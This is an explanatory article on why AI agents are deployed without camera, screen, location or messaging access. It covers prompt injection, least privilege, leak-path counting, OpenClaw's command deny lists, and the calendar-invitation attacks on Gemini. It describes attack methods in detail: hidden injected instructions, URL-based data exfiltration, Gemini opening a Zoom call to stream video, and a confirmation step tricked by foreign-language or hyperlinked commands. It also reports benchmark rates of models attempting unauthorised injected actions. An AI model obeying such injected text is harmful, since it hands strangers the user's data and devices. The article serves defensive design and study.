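# AI agents without camera, screen, location or messaging access: what leaving these capabilities out protects

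## What an agent can sense and reach, and why some of it is left out

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools over several steps. A plain chatbot only returns text, but an agent can also search a mailbox, open a web page or take a photograph if somebody has connected it to the mailbox, browser or camera. What an agent can do depends on both the model and these connections, and developers have far more control over the connections. Many developers leave out the camera, the screen (reading or recording it), the device's location, and direct access to messaging services such as text messages or WhatsApp.

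The obvious reason to leave out some of these capabilities is privacy. A less obvious reason, which occupies security researchers more, is that strangers can steer an agent through the text it reads and may then gain access to whatever the agent can reach.

### From a model's output to a camera shutter

A tool is a named operation that the agent may call, such as taking a photo or sending a message. The model does not carry out the operation itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the division of labour: the model writes a structured request, and the application around it (or a server at the provider) does the work and returns the result. In a phone app with a photo tool, the steps would go roughly like this:

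1. The application sends the model the user's request and a list of tools. Each entry gives a name, a description and the details the tool accepts, here "front" or "back" for the choice of camera.
2. The model replies with a tool call: the name of the photo tool and the word "back".
3. The application reads the call and asks the phone's operating system for a picture. The operating system checks whether the user has allowed this app to use the camera, and if so the camera fires.
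4. The application sends the picture to the model, along with the conversation so far.
5. The model calls another tool or writes its answer.

OpenAI documents the same loop for its models, with a weather lookup in place of the camera. The model receives a description of the tool and, later, a picture, but it never directly controls the camera or receives the code that does. The developer, the phone's owner and the phone's maker can therefore each stop the photo without changing the model.

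A capability is something the agent can sense or do, whatever tool, permission or account makes it possible. An agent's capability set is all the capabilities it has in one deployment. A short tool list is weak evidence of a small capability set, because some tools are very general. Anthropic, for instance, publishes ready-made tool definitions for running shell commands and for controlling a whole desktop or browser. An agent with no messaging tool can still send a message if it can move the pointer to the messaging window and type. An excluded capability is one that the deployment does not provide and that the agent cannot use, whatever it decides. A developer who wants to exclude messaging therefore has to check for other ways the agent could send a message.

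### Instructions from strangers

In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a soup recipe, and the recipe's author has added, in white letters on a white background, a request that AI assistants finish with a joke about leeks. If the summary ends with a leek joke, the injection has worked. The joke is harmless, but someone with no connection to the user has chosen part of what the user's agent did.

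In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison explains that the trick works because models cannot reliably weigh an instruction by where it came from. The user's request and the web page reach the model as a single sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

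Prompt injection lacks the complete fix that exists for SQL injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C explains that developers can pass typed text to a database in a form it will never run as a command. A language model cannot be fixed this way because it has no separate categories for data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Training and filtering make attacks less likely to succeed but do not rule them out. OpenAI took much the same view that month, calling prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025).

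A blanket rule against obeying outside text would not work either, because agents need to follow some of it, as Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. A tool's documentation is outside text that changes what an agent does, and so are the add-ons that people install for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant. These differ from an attack in who wrote the text and how far it changes the task, and current agents have poor information about the author.

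Models differ widely in how often they act on injected instructions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models in which the attacker's text presented an unauthorised action as a necessary step in the user's own task. The 15 flagship models attempted the action in 18.9% of trials on average, and the 12 cheaper models in 60.3%. One flagship, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, never attempted it, while two of the cheaper models attempted it every time. In a separate comparison, Mistral Large attempted the action in 2.7% of trials when the injection was crude and in 45.9% when it looked like part of the task. This is consistent with OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), which says that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering. Mellafe Zuvic counted attempts in a sandbox, not actual thefts, and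 a model that made no attempts on this benchmark might still do so if an attacker worded the injection differently.

Apple's *Secure your app* (2026), a talk for developers, describes two ways an injection can change what an agent does. It can change the details of an action, so that a message meant for the user's mother goes to the attacker. It can also change the action itself. When the user asks for a summary of an email, the agent can instead use its tool for reading web pages to open the attacker's page with the email's text added to the address, which sends that private text to the attacker.

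### A deputy with two masters

Security engineers called this kind of failure a "confused deputy" long before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers ran a compiler, a program that translates code, and could name a file to receive its debugging notes. The company also let the compiler write to the compiler's own directory so that it could record usage statistics, but the billing records were in the same directory. When one customer named the billing file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the debugging notes overwrote the bills.

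Every piece of code did what its programmer meant it to do. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it, and had no means of keeping them apart. The remedy Hardy favoured was to make each request carry its own proof of authority. (Hardy called that proof a "capability", an older and narrower use of the word.)

Like the compiler, an agent that reads untrusted text holds the user's authority, here over a mailbox or a phone, and in effect takes requests from anyone whose words it reads. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request for a payment, which the agent hands to a finance agent without passing on the read-only restriction. The finance agent holds a valid credential,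 so the payment goes through, and the bank cannot tell that a stranger's email started it.

*Silent Egress* (2026) adds a second problem to the one Hardy described. Hardy's compiler confused whose authority it was using, and an agent can also misjudge what its user meant. When a user asks it to fetch a page, the model has to interpret, each time, whether the request also covers following the page's instructions. Hardy's remedy does not transfer easily, since the agent would first have to know which sentence came from whom. David C therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to assume the worst case, in which an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. David C also repeats a rule of thumb from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes somebody's text, its privileges should drop to that person's. Under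 that rule, an agent reading strangers' email should not have access to the recipient's camera, because the strangers have no right to use it.

Leaving these capabilities out is a strict form of least privilege, the principle that a program should have only the access its task requires. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), mainly to limit the damage from accidents and errors, though much of today's discussion concerns attackers. For example, an agent without messaging access cannot text the wrong person when it misreads a request. They also advised designers to start from no access and add permissions, because people soon notice a mistaken refusal but may not notice a mistaken grant for years. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, apply least privilege to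 agents and add that any extra access should end as soon as the action that needed it is over.

It is hard to give an agent exactly the permissions its task needs. Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent with an Android app, whose developer knows in advance what the app does and can list the permissions it needs. An agent's task isn't known until someone types a request. "Comment on issue 745" requires write access to one comment box on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work, while "summarise issue 745" requires no write access. Working out the right permissions from each request, when the agent's memory already contains untrusted text, is still a research problem. Leaving out a whole capability is cruder, but a developer can do it before knowing the task. A bookkeeping agent, for example, will hardly ever need its user's location, so the drawback of leaving it out is limited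 to the occasional request that does need it.

### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison's 2025 essay argues that an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. Such an agent can read an attacker's instructions, fetch the user's private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated the attack, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and notes that the vendors usually responded by blocking the route through which data left. This is decent evidence that removing a channel works when fixing the model does not. The approach is less help to users who assemble their own agent from separately made tools, because no single vendor can see the combination.

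Apple has since widened the third ingredient to include any action with a side effect, such as deleting a photo. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" likewise covers changing anything as well as communicating, and recommends that developers allow an agent at most two of the three properties within a session.

The four capabilities supply these ingredients in very unequal amounts.

| Capability | What the agent can read | Outside text it lets in | What it lets the agent send or do | Other people it affects |
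|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Rooms, faces, papers, other screens | Signs, labels, any printed page in view | Take photos and video; sending them needs another channel | Bystanders, housemates, colleagues |
| Screen | Whatever any app displays | Web pages, notifications, incoming mail | Nothing by reading alone; with clicks and typing, most of what the user could do | Correspondents, people on video calls |
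| Location | Current position; over time, home, workplace and habits | Almost none | Nothing by itself | People who live or travel with the user |
| Messaging | Conversations, contacts, one-time login codes | Anything that anyone sends the user | Messages in the user's name | Correspondents, members of group chats |

Full messaging access combines all three ingredients. Anyone who knows the user's number can send text to the agent, which can read the user's private messages and send data out in a reply. Messages can also contain codes that unlock other accounts. 9to5Mac describes an automatic password changer in iOS 27, Apple's phone software, that asks for temporary access to verification codes in Messages or Mail so it can log in to accounts that require them. Location is also private, sometimes acutely so, but access to it lets in hardly any text and sends nothing, so the danger depends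 on what else the agent can access.

The last column raises a different difficulty because an agent can also harm people who did not choose it, such as a bystander in the camera's view or a friend whose messages it reads. Willison and Apple write mainly about losses to the user, who did choose the agent. Approval prompts on the user's phone don't protect the bystander or the friend.

### Counting leak paths

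A leak path is one private source the agent can read paired with one channel through which it can send data out. Data from any source can leave through any channel, so the number of paths is the number of sources multiplied by the number of channels. For example, if an agent reads four private sources (mailbox, calendar, photo library, location) and has three channels (email, text messages, web requests), it has 4 × 3 = 12 paths. Removing text messages would leave 8 paths, and removing location instead would leave 9. An agent with no channel has no leak paths, however many sources it reads.

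Because of this multiplication, an agent's access tends to grow faster than anyone intends. Microsoft's security guidance from July 2026 describes an agent connected to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection may look low-risk when a team reviews it, but together they let the agent combine data in ways nobody approved. In the invented example, a fifth source would add three paths.

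Willison counts any tool that can make a web request as a channel for stealing data, even if it only loads an image, because the address it requests can contain the stolen data. A link that the agent shows the user can also carry data out if the user clicks it. A browsing tool is therefore one of these channels, even if its developer thinks of it as read-only.

The count of leak paths doesn't measure how likely a leak is or how severe it would be. A path counts the same whether the model guarding it almost never follows injected text or always does, and a bank login code counts the same as the name of the user's city. The count also misses damage that needs no leak, which an agent with zero leak paths can still cause. For example, Apple's imaginary tea-party app has one tool that orders tea and another that deletes photos. Misusing these tools can cost the user money or destroy pictures without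 sending data anywhere.

An agent with only one path for sending data out can still leak a lot of it. *DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that checks neither the content nor the amount of data cannot prevent leaks to a destination that the agent may use and outsiders can observe. For example, an agent that can read a mailbox and reply to mail can leak the whole mailbox through its replies. Cutting twelve paths to one gives the developer only one to monitor, but somebody still has to check what passes through it.

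### Five strengths of exclusion

"The agent has no camera access" can describe very different arrangements. From strongest to weakest:

1. The hardware or account is absent. The agent runs on a server without a camera, or has no phone number from which to send a text.
2. The operating system refuses. An operating-system permission is a grant, enforced by the phone's or computer's own software, that lets an app use a sensor or protected data, and the app does not have it.
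3. The application does not offer the tool to the agent. The app could take a photo, but the list it sends the model contains no photo tool.
4. The tool needs an opt-in or approval. This is a gated capability, one that exists but stays closed until a person or a rule opens it.
5. An instruction tells the agent not to use the tool, which stays on the list.

The order reflects what would have to go wrong for the protection to fail. If there is no camera, an attacker who fully controls both the model and the app still gets no picture. If the operating system withholds permission, the attacker needs a flaw in the operating system or a user willing to grant it, and the wording of injected text can't change the permission check. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast fixed limits of this kind with using a model as the guard, since an attacker can look for the 1% of cases that a model with a 99%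 rate of correct refusals gets wrong. Permissions can be too broad, though, because they usually apply to a whole app rather than one task, and some cover a great deal. Accessibility access, made for assistive software, lets an app read what is on screen and press buttons in other apps, so granting it can undo several narrower refusals.

Leaving a tool off an agent's list blocks calls to that tool, but the protection is limited. Mellafe Zuvic found that in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building agents, a call to a missing tool simply returns a "not found" result to the model. The toolkit does not treat the call as a security event, so a developer may never learn of the attempt. The omission also does nothing to restrict the tools that remain. Mellafe Zuvic examined LlamaIndex and two other toolkits, and by default none of them checked the details of a call, such as which account a payment goes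 to, against a policy before running it. A general tool like a shell can also restore a capability that was left out. This is one reason researchers have begun to measure tool exposure formally and to offer risky tools only for the tasks that need them.

An approval step can work reliably and still fail to protect a user who doesn't read or understand the question. Apple's developer framework, for example, can run a check before every tool call and block the tool if the user declines. Christodorescu and colleagues studied 11 attacks on real agent products and found a human weak link in two of them, one involving ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Time limits on access also help. Microsoft warns that temporary access with no expiry becomes permanent in practice. The iOS 27 password changer keeps its access to login codes for a period that depends on how many passwords it has to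 change.

Under the fifth arrangement, the agent keeps the capability and is only told not to use it. The agent receives that instruction in the same input as the attacker's text. Willison grants that such an instruction may make an attack less likely to work, but doubts that anyone can rely on it, because there are endless ways to phrase a malicious request.

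## An open-source assistant's rules for camera, screen, location and text messages

OpenClaw is an assistant that people install on their own computer and talk to through Telegram, WhatsApp or another chat app. Its code and documentation are public, so anyone can trace how it withholds a capability and how the rules have changed. Each installation has a central program called the gateway, which holds the settings, receives the user's chat messages and passes on the agent's requests. Phones and other computers can join the gateway as "nodes", which OpenClaw's *Nodes* describes as companion devices that offer the gateway commands such as taking a photo or showing a notification. A phone that joins as a node works like a webcam on a desktop computer, but it also has a location, a contact list and perhaps a SIM card.

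The operator is the person who runs the gateway. The operator often owns the phone too, but when a family or team shares one gateway, it matters which members can switch a capability on.

### From a chat message to a photograph

Suppose a user at work asks the assistant whether the cat has eaten, and one of the nodes is an old Android phone on a kitchen shelf. The agent requests the command `camera.snap`. OpenClaw's *Node command policy* sets three conditions on the gateway's side, and the phone adds its own:

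1. The phone declares the command. When the app connects, it sends the gateway a list of the commands it offers, and the gateway will not forward anything missing from that list.
2. The operator approves the command. Pairing a device only lets it connect, and OpenClaw keeps a separate approval for what the device may then do. A new node has no working commands until that approval. If an app update adds commands later, the old ones carry on and the new ones wait.
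3. The gateway's allowlist contains the command. The gateway builds this list from defaults for each platform, certain commands that the operator approved for desktop machines, and any names the operator has added. No platform's defaults include `camera.snap`, so the operator has to add it.
4. The phone permits the command. Android must have granted the app camera permission, and the app's own "Allow Camera" switch must be on.

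According to OpenClaw's *Camera capture*, the camera switch is off by default on Macs, Linux machines and new Android installations, but on by default on iPhones. On phones the app must also be open on the screen, so the agent can't take pictures while the phone is asleep. Each type of refusal has its own error code, so the operator can see whether the switch, the permission or the closed app blocked the photo. If every check passes, the phone returns a JPEG, by default from the front camera and at most 1,600 pixels wide. The `camera.clip` command records up to 60 seconds of video, with sound unless the request turns it off.

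An injected instruction can make the agent ask for a photo, but its wording does not affect the four checks. The agent also cannot add `camera.snap` to the allowlist itself. Since version 2026.4.23, the agent can change only a narrow set of settings, mostly about prompts and models, according to *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr*, an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws.

The operator's approval is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the operator may never review the commands. By default, OpenClaw automatically approves a new node's first set of commands if it can reach the machine over SSH, a standard remote-login protocol, and confirm the device's key there. OpenClaw treats this as evidence that the operator owns the machine, which is a reasonable basis for letting it join but doesn't show that the owner wants the agent to use everything on it. A node that joins only because it is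 on a trusted network is connected but gets no commands.

### Commands that need an opt-in

OpenClaw classes ten commands as dangerous or privacy-heavy and blocks them until the operator opts in. Five of them take photos (`camera.snap`), record video clips (`camera.clip`), record the screen (`screen.record`), and send and search text messages (`sms.send` and `sms.search`). The other five turn a motorised camera, add contacts, calendar entries and reminders, and summarise health data.

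The operator opts in by adding the command's exact name to a list in the settings file. The entry stays until somebody deletes it, so OpenClaw's node policy does not require a new decision before each photo. Because the entry names only the command, an operator who allows `camera.snap` for the kitchen phone also allows it for every other approved node that declares it, including the phone the user carries around. Only the settings on that phone can then block it.

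A second list holds commands the operator denies, and a denial always overrides a default or an opt-in. If an operator denies `camera.clip`, it stays denied even if a later edit or a new version of the software adds it to the allowed commands.

The agent can use text messages only if they are allowed both by the Android permission on the phone and by an opt-in on the gateway. OpenClaw's *Node device commands* explains that these settings are independent, so tapping "allow" on the phone doesn't change the gateway. Reading and sending are also enabled separately, so an operator can let the agent search messages for a delivery time without letting it text anyone. That agent could still read login codes and strangers' texts, but it would need another channel to send them out.

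### Location: open at the gateway, off on the phone

OpenClaw handles location in nearly the opposite way. By default, the gateway allows `location.get` on iPhones, Android phones, Macs and Windows computers, with no opt-in. But location sharing is off by default on the device itself, according to OpenClaw's *Location command*. The owner can choose "While Using", which works only when the app is open, and Android builds from outside Google's Play store also offer "Always". The operating system must also permit whichever level the owner picks.

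OpenClaw's sample of a full location reply gives latitude and longitude to five decimal places, an accuracy of 12.5 metres, and the altitude, speed and heading. A separate switch turns precise location off. On Android, the app then places the phone on a 2-kilometre grid with slowly changing random offsets, presumably to stop anyone working out the true position by averaging many replies. It also leaves out altitude, speed and heading, and reports an uncertainty of at least 2,000 metres. This is about as useful as the exact position for a question about the weather. Turning the switch off does not take back positions the phone has already sent.

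This arrangement lets the person whose location would be shared decide whether to share it. On a shared gateway, the operator cannot turn on somebody else's location from the settings file. But if an owner turns sharing on for one trip and forgets about it, nothing else blocks access unless the operator has also denied `location.get`.

### What the opt-in list leaves open

Even if an operator leaves the opt-in list untouched, an agent may still get camera, screen or messaging access through the platform defaults or the approval step.

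| Capability | Command outside the opt-in list | What it provides | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | `photos.latest` (iPhone, Android) | Recent pictures from the photo library | The phone's photo permission |
| Screen | `mobile.ui.observe` (Android) | What other apps display | The app's Accessibility Control switch |
| Screen | `screen.snapshot` (desktops) | A still picture of the screen | Approval of the node; on a Mac, the Screen Recording permission |
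| Screen | `desktop.stream` (desktops) | A live view of the desktop | Approval of the node; the desktop sharing switch, which starts on |
| Messaging | `contacts.search` (iPhone, Android) | Names and contact details | The phone's contacts permission |
| Messaging | `notifications.list`, `notifications.actions` (Android) | Incoming notifications, and the means to answer them | Android's and the app's own settings |

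`photos.latest` gives an agent less power than the camera does in one respect, because the user chose to take each picture. But people photograph passports, prescriptions and other people's children, and an agent that can fetch recent pictures can see these without calling `camera.snap`.

The desktop commands are a bigger gap because they provide much the same information as `screen.record`. Ten snapshots of a bank statement show as much as a ten-second video of it. The operator has to deliberately add an entry to the settings file to allow video, but snapshots become available once a pairing request that includes them is approved. With automatic SSH approval, that may happen without anyone looking at the request.

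Notification access matters most for messaging, because an agent that cannot send a text through `sms.send` may still be able to answer one from its notification. When OpenClaw added the `notifications.actions` command on Android, the command could open, dismiss and reply to notifications. The gateway allows it by default. The agent could also reply in any chat app whose notifications accept replies. A stranger's message might also reach the agent through the list of notifications it reads.

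In terms of leak paths, take an Android phone whose owner has granted every permission and whose operator has opted in to nothing. The gateway's defaults let the agent read at least six private sources on it: notifications, contacts, calendar, call log, reminders and recent photos. Replying to notifications is one channel out, which makes six leak paths. Denying `notifications.actions` removes all six, whereas denying `photos.latest` removes one. (If the owner has also switched on Accessibility Control, `mobile.ui.act` adds another channel, because it can press buttons in other apps.)

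### A configuration that excludes all four

The following entry in OpenClaw's settings file, `openclaw.json`, closes the direct commands and the gaps in the table that reach the camera's pictures, the screen or messages:

```json5
{
  gateway: {
    nodes: {
      commands: {
        allow: [],
        deny: [
          "camera.snap", "camera.clip", "photos.latest",
          "screen.record", "screen.snapshot", "desktop.stream",
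          "mobile.ui.observe", "mobile.ui.act", "computer.act",
          "location.get",
          "sms.send", "sms.search",
          "notifications.list", "notifications.actions",
        ],
      },
    },
  },
}
```

The three outer lines only say where the setting belongs: the gateway's rules for commands on nodes. The empty `allow` list opts in to nothing. In the `deny` list:

- The camera line blocks photos, video clips and recent pictures from the library.
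- The next line blocks recording, snapshots and live viewing of the screen.
- The line after it blocks reading and operating other apps on an Android phone, and operating the pointer and keyboard on a computer.
- `location.get` blocks location requests even if the phone's owner has turned sharing on.
- The last two lines block sending and searching text messages, then reading and answering notifications.

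Command names must be exact, so an entry such as `camera.*`, meant to cover every camera command, would have no effect. OpenClaw's security check warns about such entries and also warns when an operator has opted in to a dangerous command, according to *fix(security): harden gateway command/audit guardrails*, a change to OpenClaw's code.

These lines govern only nodes, but the agent can also get messages and screen access directly through the gateway. Telegram and WhatsApp messages arrive at the gateway, so the deny list doesn't block them. To exclude messaging altogether, the operator would have to disconnect the chat accounts and talk to the assistant through its web page instead. The connections to those accounts have also had security flaws. OpenClaw can operate the gateway's own desktop without a paired node, so an operator who wants no screen access must also leave that feature off,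 and ideally run the gateway on a machine with no desktop.

An approved computer may also offer `system.run`, which runs shell commands under its own approval rules and could undo much of the list's effect. An operator who needs none of a phone's abilities can more simply leave the phone unpaired.

Without these capabilities, the user can no longer ask the assistant to check on the cat by camera, and the assistant can't read out a delivery notification or say which train station is nearest. It can still search contacts, read the calendar and list reminders on a phone. Those sources are private too, and calendar entries often include addresses, so they may reveal where the user will be at a given time even without access to location.

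### How the defaults have moved

OpenClaw's rules were far looser at first. Its early, undated gateway code allowed `camera.snap`, `camera.clip` and `screen.record` by default on iPhones, Android phones and Macs, and `sms.send` on Android. If the gateway didn't recognise a device, it allowed every command on the combined list. This was the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to start from no access.

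By early 2026, the setup program blocked six commands on new installations, including those for photos, video clips and screen recording. According to a comment in the code, these commands were "high risk" and users should turn them on explicitly. The six did not include texting, although it was already on the gateway's list of dangerous commands. OpenClaw's *fix(security): harden sms.send dangerous-node defaults* corrected this by making the setup program use the gateway's list. The same change added texting to a group of commands that an operator could turn on from chat for a limited time, which was 30 seconds in the change's test.

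Around the same time, another OpenClaw change, *fix(gateway): block node.invoke exec approvals*, removed two default commands for reading and changing a node's approval settings. If those commands had stayed, a request sent to a computer could have changed the rules for later requests.

Desktop control has since become easier to enable. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Computer use* described `computer.act`, which moves the pointer and types, as "dangerous and disarmed by default". The current policy includes it in the gateway's defaults for Macs, Windows and Linux. Someone must still switch on computer control locally before a node offers it, and the operator must approve the pairing update that includes it.

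`desktop.stream` appears to have changed in the same way. OpenClaw's *Command policy*, apparently an older copy of the current page, lists it among the commands that need an opt-in. The current page groups it with the desktop commands that become available on approval, and lists desktop sharing as on by default. Neither copy is dated, so their order is an inference. If it is right, an operator who relied on the old default could lose the opt-in requirement by upgrading, while one who had denied `desktop.stream` by name would still have it blocked.

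The rules for location have been steadier. OpenClaw (2026) has documented location access as off by default since 4 January 2026. *Location command*, as shipped with version 2026.6.9, offered Android users location access only while the app was open. OpenClaw added the "Always" setting later.

Upgrades can also widen access that has nothing to do with nodes. According to OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2*, if an operator runs several agents on one gateway and has left certain settings unset, agents with the relevant tools can now read other agents' conversations, including those of other users. Operators who had explicitly set a narrower rule were unaffected. Explicitly denying the four capabilities is also safer than relying on the defaults, even if both have the same effect at installation, because an upgrade can change the defaults.

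### A flaw in the screen recorder

Leaving a feature turned off also protects against undiscovered mistakes in its code. *CVE-2026-43567*, by the security company SentinelOne, explains how OpenClaw's screen-recording tool could write a file outside the workspace, the folder set aside for the agent. A request can specify where the tool saves its video, and a guard should keep that file inside the workspace. But the guard checked only a parameter named `path`, and the recorder used `outPath`, so the guard never examined the destination.

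GitHub's *GHSA-JF25-7968-H2H5* (2026), published on 17 April, rated the flaw moderate and reported a fix in version 2026.4.10. GitLab's *GHSA-jf25-7968-h2h5* (2026) scored its severity at 4.3 out of 10, while *CVE-2026-43567* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gave it 7.1 on the newer version of the same scale and 6.5 on the older one. GitHub assessed that the flaw let an attacker put files where they did not belong but did not expose private data, so it differs from the danger most people have in mind when they refuse screen recording.

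An operator who had kept `screen.record` disabled was very probably safe from this flaw, because the gateway would have refused the recording, leaving no video to save. This protection worked even if the operator didn't know about the bug or hadn't installed the fix. An operator who had enabled screen recording for a harmless purpose, such as capturing a software demonstration, had also exposed the computer's files to a mistake in a different part of the program.

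The code that enforces the exclusions can also have bugs. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-35648* (2026), OpenClaw versions before 2026.3.22 did not recheck commands queued for a node, so a command could still run after the operator had tightened the rules. OSV rates this flaw as low in severity, at 2.3 out of 10. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* includes another fix that rechecks the policy as the gateway hands over a command, and one that applies a denial of screen capture to a component called Logbook. A deny entry works only if every part of the program that can reach the screen checks it. On a Mac, withholding the Screen Recording permission gives the operator a second barrier that does not depend on OpenClaw's code.

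## Camera and location: the calendar-invitation attacks on Gemini

OpenClaw protects the camera with checks on the command that takes a photo, but an agent that can open other apps may reach the camera without using that command. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, showed this with Gemini, Google's assistant. They put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations and sent them to their own Google accounts. Gemini followed the instructions when the account's owner asked about upcoming meetings. In one experiment, it opened a Zoom call that showed the user's video to the attacker. In another, it opened a web page, which revealed the phone's approximate location to the attacker's server.

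### From an invitation to a video call

In Gemini, a central model called the orchestrator reads the user's request and passes parts of it to specialised agents for Google Calendar, Gmail, home appliances and so on. On Android, a "Utilities" agent can open links and other apps. Google had restricted these agents so that only the orchestrator can start another agent, and each agent keeps its working material private and returns only its answer.

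The attack got through because the Calendar agent's answer contained the attacker's text:

1. The attacker sends an invitation with instructions in its title. Depending on the recipient's settings, Google Calendar may add it automatically.
2. The user asks Gemini about the week's events, and the Calendar agent fetches them, including the attacker's title.
3. The Calendar agent returns the list to the orchestrator, so the instructions enter the main conversation.
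4. The instructions tell the orchestrator to wait for an ordinary reply. When the user says thank you, the orchestrator has the Utilities agent open the attacker's link.

The attacker needs only the victim's email address. A user can set Google Calendar to add invitations only from known senders, but Google warns that this may show senders that they are not in the user's contacts. The setting also does little against someone the user knows, and Nassi and colleagues give a boss or spouse as examples of people who might want to track the user.

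Users can also disconnect the calendar. According to Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps*, Gemini cannot connect to calendar apps while the "Keep Activity" setting is off. But the researchers also triggered the Zoom call with an email, so a user who disconnects only the calendar still has an inbox that strangers can write to.

### Fourteen scenarios and their ratings

The study covers three assistants: Gemini's web app, its mobile app and the Gemini-powered Google Assistant. It describes 14 scenarios in five threat classes.

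| Threat class | How it works | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The text changes Gemini's answers in one conversation | Offensive content, spam, phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | The text gets into Gemini's saved memory | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | The agent that read the text misuses its own tools | Deleting or adding calendar events |
| Automatic agent invocation | A different agent acts | Opening windows, turning on a boiler, switching lights |
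| Automatic app invocation | Another app on the phone opens | Downloading a file, locating the user, streaming video, stealing meeting details, stealing emails, spreading a worm |

The evidence is stronger for some attacks than for others. For disinformation, the paper relies on another researcher's earlier blog post, and it presents the worm as something an attacker could build from the email theft. The other demonstrations show that an attack can work on a real product, but not how often it would.

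To rate the scenarios, the researchers adapted a risk standard from the car industry. A scenario's impact is the worst of its financial, operational, safety and privacy effects. Its likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, with higher scores for easier attacks. For the camera and location scenarios, the paper's description implies these scores:

- equipment: 3 (a laptop is enough)
- expertise: 2
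- window of opportunity: 3
- knowledge of the target: 2 (an email address)
- preparation time: 3 (less than a day)
- user interaction: 2 (a routine question about meetings or mail)

The average is 15 ÷ 6 = 2.5, which counts as "very likely" because the threshold is 2.4. Streaming the user's video has a critical privacy impact, so its overall risk is critical. The overall risk of locating the user is high rather than critical, because the method gives only a neighbourhood or town, which makes the privacy impact moderate.

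The paper reports that 73% of the threats are rated high to critical, but its list of 14 has four critical, two very high and four high, which is 71%. The 73% would fit 11 out of 15, perhaps because the calendar and email versions of the video scenario were counted separately.

The researchers also estimated how much risk would remain with defences they proposed. The defences include stricter separation between agents, user confirmation for actions that involve outside data, and a comparison of what Gemini does with and without that data. With them, the video scenario falls to medium and the location scenario to low. These estimates are not a retest of the fixes Google released. Small changes in judgement could also change the new ratings. The six scores now add up to 7, for an average of 1.17, and "unlikely" ends at 1.2. One more point on any factor would raise video to high and location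 to medium.

### The capability behind both attacks

In the video scenario, Gemini opened a Zoom link, and Zoom, which already had Android's permission to use the camera, sent the video. Gemini never operated the camera itself, so denying Gemini camera access would not have protected the user.

The Zoom attack would have failed if Gemini had been unable to open links in other apps, though the same invitation could still have made it delete calendar events or open the windows of the user's flat. Denying Zoom access to the camera would also have blocked the picture, but the phone might still have joined a stranger's meeting with its microphone on, and the user would have had to give up ordinary video calls.

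The location scenario also depended on Gemini's ability to open links. Gemini opened the phone's browser at a page on the researchers' server, which recorded the phone's IP address, the number that tells a server where to send its reply. The researchers estimated the phone's location from that address, not from GPS, so turning off location access for Gemini and the browser would not have helped. Without the ability to open links, Gemini could not have visited the page itself, but it could still have shown the user a malicious link, and tapping it would have revealed the same address.

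All six scenarios in the last row of the table use the link opener, including three of the four scenarios the paper rates critical. In one, Gemini sent the titles of six meetings to an outside server by putting them in a web address. Through the link opener, an attacker could extract anything Gemini could read and also reach apps that had their own permissions. Removing it would make Gemini somewhat less convenient, since users could no longer ask it to open a website or join a meeting.

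### Google's fixes and a later way around them

The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to develop fixes. In a response printed in the paper, Google describes three main changes. Gemini now asks for confirmation before more kinds of sensitive action, including actions that cross from one app to another or control a device. Google also improved its detection of suspicious links and added a classifier that filters out malicious instructions. Google says the defences worked when it reran the original attacks and many variations in internal tests.

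Google therefore kept the capability and added a check before Gemini can use it. For someone who often joins meetings by voice, this is more useful than removing the capability.

In August 2025 SafeBreach, the security company that Yair worked for, told Google about a way around the confirmation step. The attack used message notifications, including ones from WhatsApp and Slack, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications*. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *谷歌Gemini语音助理曝漏洞，黑客利用特殊构造通知信息为AI“下毒”* (2026), describes two versions:

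- The attacker writes a harmless question in the user's language and adds a command in a language the user can't read. The user says yes to the question, and Gemini takes the yes as approval of the command.
- The attacker hides the real question in a hyperlink, which Gemini skips when it reads a message aloud. The user hears something ordinary, says yes, and approves an action that Gemini never mentioned.

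SafeBreach showed that an attacker could control smart-home devices or change the phone numbers in a user's contacts. Google mitigated the problem in mid-November 2025, about three months after the report, by improving its classifier.

SafeBreach's reported outcomes involved neither video nor location, so they don't establish that the Zoom or location attack worked again. But the confirmation step was one of Google's main defences against both attacks, and it failed when the user said "yes" to one thing and Gemini treated it as agreement to another. A better classifier would not rule out another such trick, whereas an assistant that cannot open links would not need to judge whether the user had agreed to open one.

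### What a camera shows

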